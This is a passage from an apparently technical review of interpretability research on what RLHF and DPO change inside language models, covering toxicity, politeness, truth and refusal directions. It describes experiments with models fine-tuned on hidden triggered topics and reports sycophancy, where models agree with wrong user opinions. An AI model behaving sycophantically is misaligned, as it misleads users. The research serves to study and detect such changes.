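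The penalty also doesn't stop the crosscoder from splitting a shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. If each of these features has a vector of length 1, their total length is 2, the same as for one shared feature with a vector of length 1 in each model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with vectors that pointed in the same direction.

To detect false features, they calculated which multiple of each feature's chat vector best fitted the base activations and which best fitted the chat activations. The ratio of the base multiple to the chat multiple is near 0 for a feature that exists only in the chat model and near 1 for a feature equally present in both. In the example above, the ratio is 0.4, which correctly shows that the base model has the concept.

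They then trained a crosscoder without the length penalty, using BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of texts. Splitting a concept then uses two of those places instead of one. Most of the standard crosscoder's chat-only features failed the test for being specific to the chat model, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's passed.

These features also affected the output. Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's ordinary predictions. Adding the whole dictionary reduced this divergence by 78 per cent near the start of a reply, but by only 59 per cent over full replies. Over full replies, adding the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct reduced it slightly more than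 the dictionary did, so an accurate list of features can still miss much of what changed.

Several of the chat-only features are close to the functions Balashov suggested. One was active when the user stated something false, another when the user asked about the model's feelings, and several for different kinds of refusal. However, about 40 per cent of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, which may reflect SFT rather than RLHF.

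The method also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new situations, which Minder and colleagues call a significant limitation. This matters for RLHF, which could make a model more polite by activating an existing representation of courtesy more often.

### Comparing the feedback a model learned with the feedback it received

Even a comparison that isolated RLHF from SFT would not show whether the model learned the preference its trainers intended. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues tried to measure this directly in their 2024 conference paper, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*. They use "learned feedback patterns" to mean the changes in activations during RLHF that make a model's outputs score better.

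In one task, they used PPO to train three models, with 70 to 160 million weights, to continue film reviews positively. The reward was the sum of human sentiment ratings for the words in the text, divided by five and kept within fixed limits. A text with the words "great" (3.1) and "loved" (2.9), and no other rated words, would get a reward of 1.2.

To estimate what each model had learned, Marks and colleagues:

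1. trained sparse autoencoders on the feed-forward activations of the five layers whose weights had changed most;
2. made positive, neutral and negative versions of the same sentence, such as "That movie was great", "okay" and "awful";
3. measured how far the positive and negative versions were from the neutral one in activation space, counting the distance for the negative version as below zero;
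4. trained a probe, here a linear regression, to predict these distances from the autoencoder's output;
5. compared the probe's predictions with the original word ratings.

The agreement was weak, with a Kendall's tau of 0.042, 0.093 and 0.023 for the three models. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Only the 0.093 was statistically significant. The probes were better at telling positive words from negative ones, and gave the correct sign to 76 to 82 per cent of positive words and 84 to 92 per cent of negative ones. For one model, the probe predicted −0.81 for "precious", although the word's rating was 2.7.

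Such an error could mean that the model learned something wrong about "precious" or that the probe mismeasured what the model learned. Marks and colleagues consider both explanations. They found that the probe was more accurate for words the model generated often, which suggests the model may have learned less about rare words. But distance from a neutral sentence is an indirect measure of reward, since two words can differ in meaning in many ways besides sentiment.

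They also trained models with DPO to prefer either helpful, harmless answers or toxic ones. Probes then classified activations as positive or negative with at least 99.8 per cent accuracy. This is weak evidence of what DPO changed, because the positive and negative texts differed in how toxic or harmful they were, and a language model may well represent that difference before any preference training. For the sentiment task, the baseline was an untrained probe. Applying a trained probe to the pre-RLHF model would better test what RLHF added.

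An intervention gave modest support for the features in the sentiment task. Marks and colleagues set to zero the features that GPT-4 had labelled as relevant to the task. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and did not change in the third.

### Reading the average activation difference

A simpler method skips the dictionary and averages the difference between two models' activations over many unrelated texts. Effects that depend on a particular text tend to cancel out, leaving any constant shift that training added. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 samples of ordinary text. For each of the first five token positions, they calculated

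average difference = mean of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

in the middle layer. They interpreted the result by converting it into the tokens most closely associated with it, and by adding a scaled copy to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote.

One of the models studied acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. The average difference in its activations corresponded to tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and adding this difference to the activations made the model bring cats into a joke about a barista and a physicist. The texts used to calculate the difference were unrelated to the training topic.

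The full test covered 33 models with known changes, including false facts, bad medical advice and a secret word. An agent built on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had learned, and another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant the agent had found the general topic or purpose. With the activation results and five chances to question the models, the agent scored at least 2 for 91 per cent of the models and at least 4 for 30 per cent. Without those results, the figures were 39 and 1 per cent, even with 50 chances to question the models.

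The average difference also had a causal effect on the models' predictions. When the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along that direction with the original model's, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them. They take this as evidence that the model overfit, learning to signal the training topic everywhere because every training example shared it.

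### Training a model to describe its own weight difference

The methods so far leave a person or a separate agent to interpret the activations. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, instead train an adapter that makes a modified model describe its own modification. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning. The adapter is a LoRA correction, and the training procedure first makes many modified copies M₁, M₂, … of one model, each with a known description yᵢ. With the copies fixed, it then trains a single adapter A to minimise

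average of −log p(yᵢ | question, Mᵢ + A)

The adapter has to work for all the copies, so it cannot memorise one answer. If training succeeds, adding the adapter to a new copy and asking the same question produces a description of that copy's change.

Each copy in the first set learned to mention one hidden topic, such as the NBA, but only after a trigger message that began with "Your SEP code is" and a particular three-digit prefix. It learned from 270 questions with answers that GPT-4o mini wrote in the role of a fan of the topic. The training also kept the copy's output close to the original model's when the trigger was missing or wrong. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 of these copies for each model, all with rank-1 LoRA updates, and set aside 100 for testing.

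The test question was "What topic were you trained on?", asked without the trigger. A language model graded each answer from 1 (an unrelated topic) to 5 (nearly the same topic). For comparison, another language model guessed the topic from the modified model's answers to 20 ordinary questions, with or without the trigger in front of each.

| Model | 20 questions | 20 questions with trigger | Adapter |
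|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2.12 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.38 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.82 | 4.72 | 4.71 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.46 | 4.62 | 4.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.55 | 4.62 | 4.82 |

The adapter did about as well as questioning a model whose trigger was already known. It also worked on a kind of trigger it hadn't been trained on, an invisible character in the user's message. It scored 4.66 when the character was at the start and 4.58 when it was at a random position.

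The second set of copies tested longer descriptions. Each copy learned from 100 invented news stories based on one headline, but never saw the headline itself. The adapter then had to produce that headline, and scored 4.22 for Qwen3 4B and 4.56 for Gemma 3 4B. Asking the modified model to write a story and then summarising it scored 3.65 and 4.11, so a simple prompt revealed much of the change in this task.

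The failures are more relevant to RLHF. An adapter trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 and 1.08 at recovering headlines in the two models, and one trained on headlines scored 1.22 and 1.16 at identifying hidden topics. Asking the modified models directly, without an adapter, produced similar scores. An adapter trained to report the three-digit trigger instead of the topic got none of the 100 test cases right in any of the five models.

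The results were also mixed when training had changed all the weights, as RLHF usually does, instead of adding a LoRA correction. The topic adapter still scored 4.58 for Gemma 3 4B, but its score for Qwen3 4B fell to 2.75, with 43 per cent of answers getting the lowest grade.

Goel and colleagues did not test any RLHF update. They made every modification through supervised training on synthetic data, each with one topic or headline for the adapter to identify. They also leave open whether the adapter interprets the weight difference itself or the activations that difference produces.

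### From planted changes to RLHF

The clearest answers so far concern narrow changes that researchers planted. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* also tests broader training and finds that chat tuning leaves little or no detectable trace in the average activation difference. Adding unrelated text to the training data of the narrowly finetuned models also weakened their traces. With equal amounts of training examples and unrelated text, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2.

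Training can change a model's activations considerably even when the average shift is zero. Suppose RLHF moves activations along an "apology" direction by +0.9 on the one prompt in ten that contains a complaint, and by −0.1 on the others. These shifts average to zero, although the model now behaves differently in both situations. To find such a change, researchers would have to guess in advance which kinds of prompt matter and average over each kind separately.

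Diff Interpretation Tuning lacks training examples from full RLHF runs. With Qwen3 4B, the adapter's score rose from 3.24 after training on 72 modified copies to 4.49 after 582. Each copy took about 29 seconds to train and cost less than two cents, so making thousands was easy. Full RLHF runs cost far more, and nobody has a complete description of what each one changed, which the adapter would need as the correct answer in training. Goel and colleagues expect larger and more varied training sets to help, but the lack of transfer between two simple tasks suggests that the sets would need considerable variety.

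Crosscoders are better suited to broad changes because they can list many features at once. The most direct next step would be to train a BatchTopK crosscoder on a model's SFT and DPO checkpoints, such as those of Tülu 3 8B. The crosscoder's limitations would still apply, including its failure to reconstruct a large part of the activations.

Researchers could also plant a change within realistic preference training. They could run DPO on varied preference data in which a known share of the pairs favours the more courteous answer, then reduce that share until each method stops detecting the preference for courtesy. This would show how strong a preference must be for a method to detect it among everything else the model learns. An ordinary RLHF model has no planted change to check against, so researchers would need to test a description such as "apologises more after complaints" on new prompts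 and by intervening on the features behind it.

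## Politeness and toxicity

Researchers need to decide what counts as polite before looking for the weights that make a model polite. RLHF defines politeness only implicitly, as whatever manner of writing the preference data rewards. Most of the detailed research concerns toxicity, a narrower behaviour that includes insults, obscenity and similar abuse, and that automatic classifiers can score.

### What preference data rewards in manner

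Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for the features of a reply that predict people's choices in seven preference datasets. They represented each reply by a text embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and subtracted one embedding from the other for each pair of replies. A sparse autoencoder broke these differences into 32 features per dataset, and a language model wrote a description of each. They then fitted

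chance that people prefer reply A = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

so that β measures the effect of the feature among replies of similar length. They report this effect as a change in win rate. If the effect is 14 points, a reply with the feature beats an otherwise similar reply without it roughly 57 per cent of the time.

These are some of the features related to manner:

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Effect on win rate (points) |
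|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | Neutral tone without profanity | +14 |
| HH-RLHF | Generic closing question, such as "Anything else?" | +8 |
| HH-RLHF | Affirmation or good wishes | 0 |
| HH-RLHF | Does not acknowledge the user's thanks | −5 |
| LMArena (votes by users of a public chatbot site) | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Leaves out pleasantries and commentary | +5 |
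| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| PRISM (conversations about values and contested topics) | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

Some of the smaller effects may be noise, because only 15 of the 24 features listed for HH-RLHF and 7 of the 22 for LMArena were statistically significant. In LMArena, leaving out pleasantries appears to help by 5 points, but answering without commentary or small talk, a very similar feature, appears to hurt by 6.

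The datasets also differ in the manners they reward. Flippant jokes raise a response's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in HH-RLHF. LMArena users prefer an informal tone, while PRISM annotators strongly prefer responses without one. Two models trained on different datasets could therefore learn different manners, and finding the weights responsible in one would not necessarily identify those responsible in the other.

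The analysis leaves out much of what annotators respond to. In HH-RLHF, the features predicted annotators' choices better than chance, but the improvement was only 30 per cent of a reward model's. Movva and colleagues also computed the features from the replies alone, although whether a reply is polite often depends on what the user said.

Politeness also depends on culture. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of taarof, a Persian custom of ritual courtesy, in which leading models fell more than 40 per cent short of native speakers because they defaulted to Western directness. A model can score well on a Western measure of politeness and still be rude by other standards.

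A full account of politeness would therefore have to explain how a model avoids abuse, returns courtesies and matches its formality to the situation. Research on toxicity addresses the first of these.

### How DPO reduced toxicity in GPT-2

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 Medium with DPO to produce less toxic text, then examined how the model had changed. GPT-2 Medium is an older base model with 24 layers, each with 4,096 feed-forward neurons.

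Before training the model, they looked for the parts of it that promote toxic words. They fitted a linear probe to about 560,000 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The probe is a direction in the last layer's residual stream, and it classified 94 per cent of held-out comments correctly.

They then compared this direction with what each neuron writes. Leaving out biases, the output of a feed-forward block is

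m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = GELU(kᵢ · x)

The key vector kᵢ contains the weights leading into neuron i, and the value vector vᵢ contains the weights leading out of it. The block's non-linear function, GELU, leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative inputs into small negative activations.

Several of the value vectors most similar to the probe promoted obscenities. One promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another promoted "idiots", "stupid" and "smug". Lee and colleagues tested these vectors and the probe direction on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text. When they subtracted a scaled copy of one of the vectors that promoted obscenities from the last layer, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the probe direction instead lowered it to 0.245.

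The DPO training data consisted of 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred continuation came from ordinary GPT-2, and the rejected one came from a version of GPT-2 pushed towards toxic text using the probe. Training reduced toxicity to 0.208 but made predictions on ordinary text slightly worse. Nobody rated the pairs, and the toxic examples were generated using the same direction as the later analysis. The experiment therefore isolates one behaviour, but it is much narrower than RLHF on varied human preferences.

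Training left the toxic value vectors almost unchanged. Every set of weights that Lee and colleagues compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its values before training. A vector can change by 14 per cent of its length and still meet that threshold, but they also report an average difference in norm below 0.00001 for everything except the unembedding matrix.

DPO had made the toxic neurons less active by shifting the residual stream in a consistent direction, so that it matched the neurons' key vectors less well. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset, and they traced it to many small changes in the value vectors of earlier layers.

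Most of those value vectors had moved in the direction opposite to the offset. These changes still contribute to the offset because most neurons are inactive on any given text, and GELU gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation. Multiplying a change by a negative activation reverses its direction.

Suppose that each of 4,000 inactive neurons in a layer has an activation of −0.1, and DPO moves each of their value vectors by 0.0005 against the offset. The layer then adds

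4,000 × (−0.1) × (−0.0005) = 0.2

along the offset, and ten such layers add 2. Consider a toxic neuron in a later layer whose key vector has length 1 and points directly against the offset. If its input was 1.5 before training, it is now −0.5, and its activation falls from 1.40 to −0.15. None of the neuron's own weights had to change.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty encourages many tiny changes rather than a few large ones, because the tiny changes disturb the model's other abilities less.

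The model could still produce toxic text after DPO. Multiplying the key vectors by ten in the seven neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe raised toxicity from 0.208 to 0.458, about its level before DPO, with almost no effect on ordinary text.

They describe this as enlarging the regions of the residual stream that activate the toxic neurons. But in the formula above, multiplying kᵢ by ten doesn't change the sign of kᵢ · x, so the neurons would be active on the same inputs, only about ten times as strongly. (GPT-2 also adds a bias to each neuron's input, which complicates this slightly.) The experiment shows that amplifying a few neurons can bring toxicity back, but not that DPO reduced toxicity by making them less active.

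### How much of the reduction comes from toxic neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested that claim in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They trained GPT-2 Medium and three newer models with DPO on the same kind of preference pairs. Then, in each original model, they set the activations of the toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If quieting these neurons explained the effect of DPO, this change should have lowered toxicity by nearly as much as DPO did.

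The toxicity scores in the table come from a different classifier, so the GPT-2 scores are not comparable with those in the earlier study.

| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons set to DPO values | Four neuron groups set to DPO values | Activations edited without DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.203 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
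| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.216 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.125 |

The 256 neurons closest to each model's toxicity probe account for 24 per cent of the toxicity reduction from DPO in GPT-2, 16.5 per cent in Mistral, 3 per cent in Llama and 2.5 per cent in Gemma. Yang and colleagues also tried a stricter definition, which counted a neuron as toxic only if its value vector promoted words that GPT-4o judged toxic. Each model had between 3 and 59 such neurons, which accounted for 0.4 to 20 per cent of the reduction.

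The earlier explanation is partly right for GPT-2, where 0.3 per cent of the feed-forward neurons produce about a quarter of the effect. In Llama and Gemma, toxic neurons account for almost none of the effect.

To find the rest, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron contributed to the toxicity direction before and after DPO. A neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by its value vector's alignment with the probe. It can fall in four ways, depending on whether the alignment and the activation are positive or negative. The numbers here are invented:

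| Alignment with the toxicity probe | Activation before and after DPO | Contribution before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 0.50 → 0.45 | 0.100 → 0.090 |
| +0.2 | −0.10 → −0.12 | −0.020 → −0.024 |
| −0.2 | 0.50 → 0.55 | −0.100 → −0.110 |
| −0.2 | −0.10 → −0.08 | 0.020 → 0.016 |

Neurons whose value vectors point towards toxicity become less active, and those whose value vectors point away become more active. In this example, the total contribution drops from 0 to −0.028, although no single neuron changes much. The earlier explanation covers only the first row.

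Together, the four groups contain 52 to 58 per cent of feed-forward neurons. The remaining neurons contributed more to toxicity after DPO than before. The reduction in toxicity is therefore the difference between two large, opposing sets of changes.

Setting all four groups of neurons to their DPO values reproduced 85 to 121 per cent of DPO's reduction in toxicity, according to the scores in the table. Some success was to be expected, because Yang and colleagues had selected exactly the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell. The reduction could exceed DPO's probably because this selection left out the neurons whose contribution rose.

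Yang and colleagues ran a more independent test by editing activations without using the DPO model. They took the 55 per cent of neurons most aligned with the probe in either direction and changed each activation by 1 per cent, lowering it for neurons whose output points towards toxicity and raising it for those whose output points away from it. In all four models, toxicity fell at least as much as it had with DPO, though the models did somewhat worse at reproducing the continuations of Wikipedia sentences.

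So a very small shift across half the neurons is enough to produce the reduction. This doesn't prove that DPO works this way, since a different change could give the same score. Treating toxicity as a single direction is also a simplification. When Yang and colleagues split toxicity in GPT-2 into three directions, many value vectors pointed towards toxicity along one and away from it along another.

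These experiments concern activations, so they do not show which weight changes are responsible. Still, the available evidence suggests ordinary DPO lowers toxicity through small changes in much of the network. This is compatible with the reversal in GPT-2, because a few neurons can undo a reduction that many others produced.

### Opening phrases in chat models

GPT-2 continues text rather than replying to a user, so comparing chat models with their base models gives more direct evidence about courtesy. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a chat model answer 1,000 queries, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same query and the reply so far, and checked where the chat model's token ranked among the base model's predictions.

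It ranked first at 77.7 per cent of positions and in the top three at 92.2 per cent. Positions where it ranked below third are called shifted. In a separate count for three pairs of 7-billion-weight models, 5 to 7 per cent of positions were shifted.

Many of the shifted tokens were stylistic, including "Thank", "Hello", "Great" (as in "Great question"), "Please", "glad" and "sorry". Words carrying the factual content of an answer were mostly unshifted. The differences were largest at the start of a reply and faded later, which counts against Balashov's suggestion of a changed output bias, since a bias acts equally at every position.

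The method understates how differently the two models behave. The base model always continues a reply that the chat model has begun, so once the text reads "Thank you for asking! The", a polite and informative continuation is already likely. Without that opening, the base model might have repeated the question. Comparing ranks can also miss large changes in probability, since a token whose probability rises from 0.4 to 0.95 can rank first in both models.

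RLHF may change many weights even when it shifts only a small share of tokens. If 6 tokens in a 100-token reply are shifted, determining where each one belongs may still depend on weights throughout the network.

We also can't attribute these shifts to RLHF, because only one of the three pairs, Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, involved it. The chat models in the other two pairs were trained only with SFT, but the shares and many of the frequently shifted words were similar. Qwen Pilot's *Sparse but Critical* makes a similar token-level comparison for models trained with RLVR.

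Lin and colleagues also reproduced much of a chat model's manner without further training. They gave base models a system prompt and three example answers they had rewritten to be engaging and well structured. The base models then matched or beat some chat models in ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and engagement. Lin and colleagues did not rate politeness separately, but the result suggests that base models can already write courteously when the context calls for it, in which case the changed weights may mainly make courtesy the default.

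### Directions for warmth and rudeness

More recently, researchers have looked for politeness in a model's activations. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes a common method for finding persona vectors. A language model writes pairs of opposing instructions, such as one to be rude and one to be courteous, and researchers apply each pair to a set of questions. Five pairs and 20 questions give 100 differences in activations at each layer, and the average is a direction for the trait.

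Two recent studies include rudeness among the model traits they examine. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) defines "impolite" as rude, dismissive, condescending or brusque behaviour that skips social niceties. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models, defines the trait by bluntness, irritation and disregard for tact. Under both definitions, a reply can be impolite without being abusive.

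No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to localise politeness itself in the weights that RLHF changed. The work on persona vectors comes closest, but RLHF may not have altered the direction that researchers use to make a model ruder. To check, they could measure how far the average reply moves along the "impolite" direction between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, then revert parts of the weight update to see which ones cause the movement.

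Politeness may also be hard to separate from similar traits. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found that the directions for warmth and sycophancy overlap in Llama 2 7B Chat. They scored each trait with a multiple-choice test, by how often the model favoured the answer that showed the trait.

| Steering | Sycophancy (%) | Warmth (%) |
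|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, with the original directions | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, after separating the directions | 51.5 | 42.0–43.0 |

Steering against sycophancy removed more than half of the model's warmth. Ogasawara and colleagues recovered some of it by correcting for the overlap between the directions, but warmth stayed well below its original level. They think part of the link between the traits is intrinsic. Steering towards warmth hardly changed sycophancy, but this may be because sycophancy was already near its maximum.

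Training can link the two traits as well. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained for warmth also became more sycophantic. The study measured warmth by comparing how probable a text is after different introductions:

warmth = log p(text after "My friend said") − log p(text after "The stranger said")

It used several such introductions, with warm words such as "mentor" and "lover" and cold words such as "examiner" and "enemy". Formal writing tends to score low on this measure even when it is polite, so a component that makes replies warmer might not make them more polite. The PRISM annotators preferred a neutral and formal tone, which means they were rewarding something close to the opposite of warmth.

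### Whether toxicity can stand in for politeness

Toxicity is a reasonable stand-in for one part of politeness, the avoidance of abuse. The 14-point effect of a neutral, non-profane tone in HH-RLHF indicates that preference data rewards this part. Yang and colleagues expect DPO to produce similar groups of neurons for other traits with two opposing sides, and politeness could be one such trait.

One of their experiments is weak evidence of a closer link. They built a toxicity direction without a trained probe, by subtracting the average embedding of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome" from the average embedding of five obscenities. Editing activations away from the obscenities and towards the friendly words lowered toxicity in all four models. But they did not measure whether the text became more courteous, and almost any harmless words might have worked in place of the friendly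 ones.

The examples from GPT-2 show that text can become less toxic without becoming polite. Given "So I'm starting to think she's full of", the original model continued with an obscenity, and the model trained with DPO continued with "it", which is less toxic but still rude. A curt "No" in reply to a request for help would also pass a toxicity classifier.

Politeness also depends more on context than avoiding abuse does. A model can avoid abuse by suppressing certain words almost everywhere, but it should apologise only where an apology fits. RLHF could spread the suppression of abuse across half the neurons and still rely on a few attention heads to detect a complaint. The toxicity results therefore make it less likely that politeness has a small, separate set of weights, but they don't rule it out.

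A better test would repeat the neuron analysis on a chat model, using abuse-free preference pairs that have the same content but differ in courtesy. Researchers could then check whether the neurons that reduce toxicity also make replies more courteous.

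## Factual knowledge, truthfulness and refusal

"Factuality" in Balashov's question covers several properties that training could change separately. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds that it is probably Sydney. A model may store the fact that the capital is Canberra, and its activations may distinguish true statements about capitals from false ones, but it may still agree with the user and answer "Sydney". It may assign either answer a probability of 60 per cent or 99 per cent. A higher score on a factual test after RLHF could come from a change in any of these properties.

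Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, examined stored facts, truthfulness, confidence and refusal in base models and their post-trained versions. They used the base, Instruct and SFT-only versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Some tests also used Gemma 2 9B, Qwen1.5 0.5B or Llama 2 7B. None of these comparisons isolates RLHF. If post-training as a whole left something unchanged, RLHF probably did too, but SFT could have caused any change they found.

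### Locating stored facts

Causal tracing finds the points in a computation where a piece of information affects the answer. It is a form of activation patching, here within a single model. Du and colleagues:

1. ran the model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and saved the residual stream at every layer and token position;
2. ran it on a false statement that differed only in its subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France";
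3. ran the false statement again many times, each time replacing one vector with the saved one from the true statement.

Each prompt contained four labelled examples and ended with "This statement is:". The score for a position was log[P(TRUE)/P(FALSE)] after the replacement. If the model normally gives TRUE a probability of 0.1 and FALSE 0.9, the score is −2.2. If replacing the vector at one position changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the score rises to 1.4, so that vector carries information about whether the city is in France.

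They averaged the scores over pairs of statements about cities, the sizes of numbers and Spanish vocabulary, including negated versions. They also tested facts taken from the SFT data, in case the other statements were too unlike what the models had trained on. Only replacements at the subject, the object and the last token mattered. The base and Instruct maps correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets, for both Llama and Mistral. The base and SFT maps agreed almost as well, except on negated Spanish statements for Mistral, where the correlation was −0.08. But on those statements, the SFT model called most of the false ones true even without a replacement.

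These correlations probably overstate the agreement. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, so two maps match wherever neither shows a large effect. Individual entries still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model also has to combine the city with the country to judge the statement, so some similarity was likely anyway.

Causal tracing, like other forms of patching, doesn't identify the weights responsible, which may be harder to locate. Liu and colleagues looked for feed-forward neurons in Qwen3 4B that responded to swapping the subject of a factual question, but the model lost at most one of 16 correct answers when they silenced 200 of these neurons.

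Du and colleagues then copied vectors between models. Vectors from the base model nearly always restored the right answer in the trained model, but copying in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and adds new ones. If so, the base model already holds most of the knowledge that a chat model uses, which leaves less for the changed weights to store.

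### The direction that separates true from false

A direction for truth is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. Suppose a model's activations had only two dimensions. Two true statements give (3, 2) and (5, 4), and two false ones give (1, 2) and (1, 4). The averages are (4, 3) and (1, 3), so the direction is

(4, 3) − (1, 3) = (3, 0)

The second coordinate might reflect the statement's topic. It varies just as much among true statements as among false ones, so it is zero in the direction (3, 0). The dot products with this direction are 9 and 15 for the true statements and 3 for both false ones, so a threshold of 7.5 separates them. Adding the direction to the false statement at (1, 2) moves it to (4, 2), on the true side of the threshold.

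If the same calculation in the trained model gave (3, 1), the two directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with only 0.24 if it gave (1, 4).

Du and colleagues found that the truth directions of the base, SFT and Instruct versions of Llama are highly similar. They also used each direction as a probe to classify statements as true or false, computing it from five datasets and testing it on a sixth. The table gives the accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B in per cent.

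| Statements tested | Base direction in base model | Instruct direction in Instruct model | Base direction in Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish translations | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Home countries of inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Classes of animals | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Symbols of elements | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

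The base model's direction worked about as well in the Instruct model as the Instruct model's own, and it was also about as good at changing answers. Du and colleagues added the direction to the activations on false statements, or subtracted it on true ones, and measured the resulting change in the answer as a share of the largest possible change. In Llama, the Instruct model's own direction produced between 62 and 88 per cent of the largest possible change, and the base model's direction always came within 4 percentage points of it. Results for Mistral were similar.

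The statements in these tests were simple, and the models only had to call them true or false. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested more varied kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Probes trained on one kind of statement (facts, definitions, logic, fiction or ethics) worked well on the other four kinds but hardly at all on sycophantic answers. To collect those answers, the researchers asked the model science questions, repeated each with an invented biography of an expert who favoured a particular option, and kept the cases in which the model switched to that option.

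Post-training appears to have widened this separation. Ying and colleagues measured it with AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen honest answer above a randomly chosen dishonest one, where 0.5 is guessing. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 for the 70-billion-weight model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-weight model. Each model supplied its own examples of switching, so some of the difference may come from the examples.

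This result is compatible with that of Du and colleagues, because training can leave the direction for plain statements in place while changing how a model represents an answer it gives to agree with someone. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth together did work on sycophantic answers, so the chat model still had a shared direction. But steering along that direction slightly worsened the model's answers, whereas steering along directions specific to one kind of truth improved them.

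### The refusal direction

Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model in the same way, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with those of the SFT and Instruct models. To test whether the base model's direction also represented refusal in the trained models, they added it to those models' activations on 100 harmless requests and counted replies that opened with a phrase such as "I can't".

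| Trained model | Refusals with its own direction (%) | Refusals with the base direction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 100 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT only | 100 | 85 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | 68 | 27 |

The SFT version of Llama is an exception. Du and colleagues suggest that it refuses so readily that even a poorly matched direction is enough.

The low similarity in Llama has other possible causes. The base model began its response with a refusal for only 21 per cent of harmful requests, so its direction may mostly separate dangerous topics from safe ones. Du and colleagues also took the direction from a different token position in each version of Llama, choosing whichever worked best. But the base direction also transferred poorly in Gemma and Qwen, where they used the same position before and after training, so position alone can't explain the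 result.

RLHF also probably did not create the new direction. The SFT model's direction made the Instruct model refuse 98 per cent of the harmless requests, although Meta and the Allen Institute for AI had trained the two models separately from the same base. SFT seems enough to produce a refusal direction that a fully trained model shares.

### Agreeing with the user against the facts

A model is sycophantic when it shifts its answer towards what the user thinks. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model answers a neutral version of the question correctly, which excludes cases where the model simply doesn't know the answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study in which models from seven families agreed with a wrong opinion 63.7 per cent of the time on average.

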